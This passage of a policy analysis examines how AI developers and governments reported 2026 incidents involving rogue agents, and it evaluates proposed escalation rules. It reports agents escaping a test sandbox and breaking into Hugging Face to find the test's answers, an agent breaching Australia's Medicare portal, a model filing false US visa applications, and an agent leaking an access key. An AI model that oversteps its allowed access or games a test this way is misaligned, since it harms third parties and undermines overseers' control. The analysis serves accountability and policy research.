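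| Anthropic model files false US visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 8 October (State Department) | October |
| Other cases on OpenAI's list | Mostly May and June | OpenAI | Varied | Unclear | From mid-September |

Nearly all of these reports had gone out by 16 October, when three US agencies published their practices on control incidents, so those practices can't have prompted them. The OECD's definitions and reporting form were already available, but they set no deadline for reporting.

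### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI's later technical report describes how the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to some stolen login credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Neither company could have been sure of the connection from its own records.

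OpenAI therefore moved quickly once it knew, but it was much slower to recognise the warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the test, and the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of part of the test infrastructure. The responders repaired it, told the maker of the affected software about the flaw, and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day.

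These were near misses, and a warning could have helped other developers running similar tests. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, so they could not warn anyone. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Clearer guidance on near misses might have helped, since part of the problem was that staff did not understand what they were seeing.

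Guidance had little to do with the disclosure on 21 July. The victim had already gone public, and would probably have traced the intruder. Public pressure then affected how much OpenAI revealed. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. Within days, Hugging Face released a 23-page account with OpenAI's help. Fortune noted that OpenAI itself had by then added a seven-bullet update, and that the pressure continued.

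Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, contributed to the later report by assessing how the models had behaved, and OpenAI used their assessment in its own analysis. The groups helped explain the incident after the company had decided to talk about it.

### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own cybersecurity tests on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute followed on 4 August. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns lawyers against treating these incidents as one kind of failure. In the British case, for example, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped.

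Three disclosures in two weeks are unlikely to be a coincidence. After Hugging Face published, other organisations knew what to search for and had more reason to fear that someone else would find their incidents first. Anthropic's head of safeguards, David Orr, later said the company had been investigating since the Hugging Face intrusion. One victim's disclosure seems to have prompted more reports than any expert body's reporting form had.

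The institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs and, before publishing the finding, told GitHub, which hosted the software project one agent had targeted. GitHub suspended an account that an agent had created and worked with the institute to remove what the agents had left behind and notify affected users. This is close to what a reporting guide would recommend, but the British government had no settled procedure to follow. It was still studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents on 12 October, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The institute also had no customers to lose and had loosened the safeguards on purpose, so its openness is weak evidence of what a company would do.

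Anthropic told the State Department about its model's false visa applications before the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure. The company was therefore not responding to that demand, though it may have expected it.

On 6 October, two days before Anthropic contacted the State Department, Orr told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had found no breaches of Australian government systems. Nothing published since contradicts him. But Australia also runs a visa system, and its government might have wanted to know what the model had done to the American one. A government that is told only about incidents in its own systems may learn of a new kind of failure too late to prepare for it.

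### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. It had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records.

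Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. In early September, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach. OpenAI later said that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had.

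At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI described the weakness the model had found and what the model had read, and offered a briefing and evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the *Guardian* reported that the company had used AI to help write the email.

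The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, until the agency's cybersecurity team made its daily check of the inbox. The team began verifying the weakness after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. By then officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

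| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet documented the breach | 19 June–12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows and the victim does not | 12 August–10 September | 29 |
| The notice is making its way through the government | 10–19 September | 9 |
| Senior officials know and the public does not | 19–24 September | 5 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before the company wrote anything down about the breach. A reporting deadline could have shortened that stage only if the rules also required developers to search their logs. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 26 days.

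The government's own nine days also matter. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years before advanced AI. By that measure, OpenAI's email could have been out of date before anyone at Services Australia opened it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

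OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Sceptics of voluntary reporting would predict roughly this, since Hugging Face already knew about its intruder and Services Australia had noticed nothing. The difference could also have more innocent explanations, since the Hugging Face intrusion was far more serious and the Medicare breach came up in a huge review that was also turning up other cases. OpenAI did eventually warn a foreign victim that might never have found out, although no law clearly obliged it to, and a strict sceptic would not have expected that.

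### Why the companies said they had a choice

OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry on 6 October that notifying the authorities had been at their own discretion, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. He thought a law should set that standard, so that society's representatives would make more of these decisions.

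This gives some support to advocates of expert guidance, who say that the lack of a standard keeps willing parties from reporting. Existing guidance would not have settled the matter, because the breach caused no obvious harm and it was debatable whether it counted as an incident under the OECD's definition. But OpenAI did not need an agreed definition to telephone a government whose server its agent had broken into. Companies also have a reason to blame the absence of rules when a parliament asks why they did not report an incident.

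A voluntary custom among security researchers probably did influence the report. Researchers who find a flaw in someone's software usually send the owner a private description of it, often to an inbox like the one OpenAI used, and OpenAI's email reads much like one of these. The custom suits an outsider who has found a flaw but not exploited it. In this case the sender's own agent had entered the system and read the files, and advice written for reporting flaws can produce a poor report of an intrusion.

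### Australia's review and planned regulator

In September, Albanese commissioned a rapid review, led by his own department with the security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The government published its 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. The main ones fall into four groups:

- The government should consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
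- It should explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them. The model is an existing Australian rule that limits how officials may use information a company volunteers about a cyberattack.
- Departments should consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.
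- Agencies should have clearer rules for passing on reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, and should disconnect systems that do not need the internet.

The review remains secret. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The secrecy may be justified, but it means the Australian government, which is demanding openness from developers, has kept its own findings from other countries that may have the same weaknesses.

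Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, according to The Standard, but their wording is only that the government should "consider" it. He also promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator able to impose significant penalties. Under the plans, companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, accept independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The government has not defined "rapidly" in hours or days. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to specify how a company should give notice.

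OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the June breach. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts fines would work on such rich companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

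The parliamentary inquiry instead recommended, in a letter of 12 October, placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts could have shortened the 29 days in which only OpenAI knew, and perhaps the 54 before that. They would need access to the logs, which a company based in San Francisco might not grant to the Australian government.

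Expert advice has had more influence in Australia than in any of the other cases. Officials wrote 18 non-binding recommendations, and within weeks the government had committed to a law. But the government had asked for the advice after an embarrassing breach, and it has the power to legislate. The planned duties also apply only to companies and do not cover when Australia should warn other governments.

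### Cases missing from the record

OpenAI published six other cases of misbehaving agents in mid-September, as ITPro reported. Fortune counted 19 published cases by 16 October. In one case, an agent published a secret access key while trying to obtain another team's work.

Incident counts depend heavily on what is treated as one case. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* mentions a database in Vienna that has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, but it also says that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The Indian Express's *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* refers to OpenAI agents seeking information from dozens of institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The number of published cases may also rise in a given year simply because companies searched harder.

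The table includes only incidents that somebody disclosed, so it's impossible to calculate what share of incidents developers report. Of the four named cases, only Hugging Face's came to light because the victim noticed. In the other three, the organisation running the agent found the problem and could have said nothing. None of the four cases involves a Chinese developer. Chinese agents might have behaved better, their developers might not have looked for incidents, or the developers might have told only the Chinese government.

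A government with legal powers could fill in some of this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn while investigating incidents involving its models. If his investigators find serious cases that OpenAI knew about and left off its list, that would be strong evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. If they find none, OpenAI's record would look better, but the result might not apply to other companies because OpenAI is under unusually close scrutiny.

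Expert bodies have mostly worked from what the companies chose to publish. In September, the UN's scientific panel on AI presented a report that used the Hugging Face intrusion to argue that people may be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop AI agents. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, saying that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The report may affect what governments ask for next, but it appeared two months after the disclosures it drew on.

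### A stress test of escalation rules

Even a government that receives every report has to decide which ones to raise with other countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of rules for this decision and tried them on ten incidents, all from before the summer of 2026. An official works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
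2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for instance for military uses?
3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is the harm at least 4 on a five-point scale?
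6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
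| Escalate (5) | State-backed hackers spying with AI; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

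The exclusions aren't necessarily mistakes, but the last one is a problem for anyone interested in reporting. The rules excluded it because AI had not caused the shooting, but the complaint was that a company had not shared a warning.

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why existing rules miss incidents. The most relevant to the cases of 2026 is that most legal triggers, including those in the EU and California, apply only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see that its model's weights have leaked but be unable to see what the thief does with them. The third criterion therefore calls for immediate escalation of a leak or a loss of control, modeled on the International Health Regulations' short list of diseases that states must always report. Gomez and colleagues reserve this treatment for dangers where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody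 can see both the cause and the effect.

Existing rules also treat each incident separately. At its peak, xAI's Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, and each might look fairly minor to an official seeing it alone. EU rules require banks to count together computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI might have covered the 53 image uploads that OpenAI disclosed, none of which seems like an international matter by itself.

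Developers can't apply some legal thresholds because they can't tell from their logs whether a user has suffered "serious harm" to health or whether a model has infringed a fundamental right. The banking rules use quantities a company can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

The remaining problem is harm that is ongoing rather than a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Under a rule designed for events, this would count either as a permanent emergency or not at all. Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off when the rate rises well above its normal level, like those banks use for fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

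The test is useful for finding gaps but can't show how often the rules would work in practice, because Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgements. Two of the five escalations are also open to doubt. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, so the result depended on how the assessors combined lesser harms.

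If the same rules had applied in the summer, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met the third criterion, since the agents had left the environment meant to contain them. The Medicare breach is less clear. If "loss of control" covers any agent that exceeds its limits, governments would have had to coordinate over a portal that held no patient records. If it means an agent that nobody can stop, the breach was more likely a near miss and would have brought only an alert, though that could still have prompted other health ministries to check their portals.

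No such alert could have gone out before 10 September, when OpenAI first reported the breach to anyone in government. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early, and also have the least incentive to report it. They see this as a reason to make reporting mandatory.
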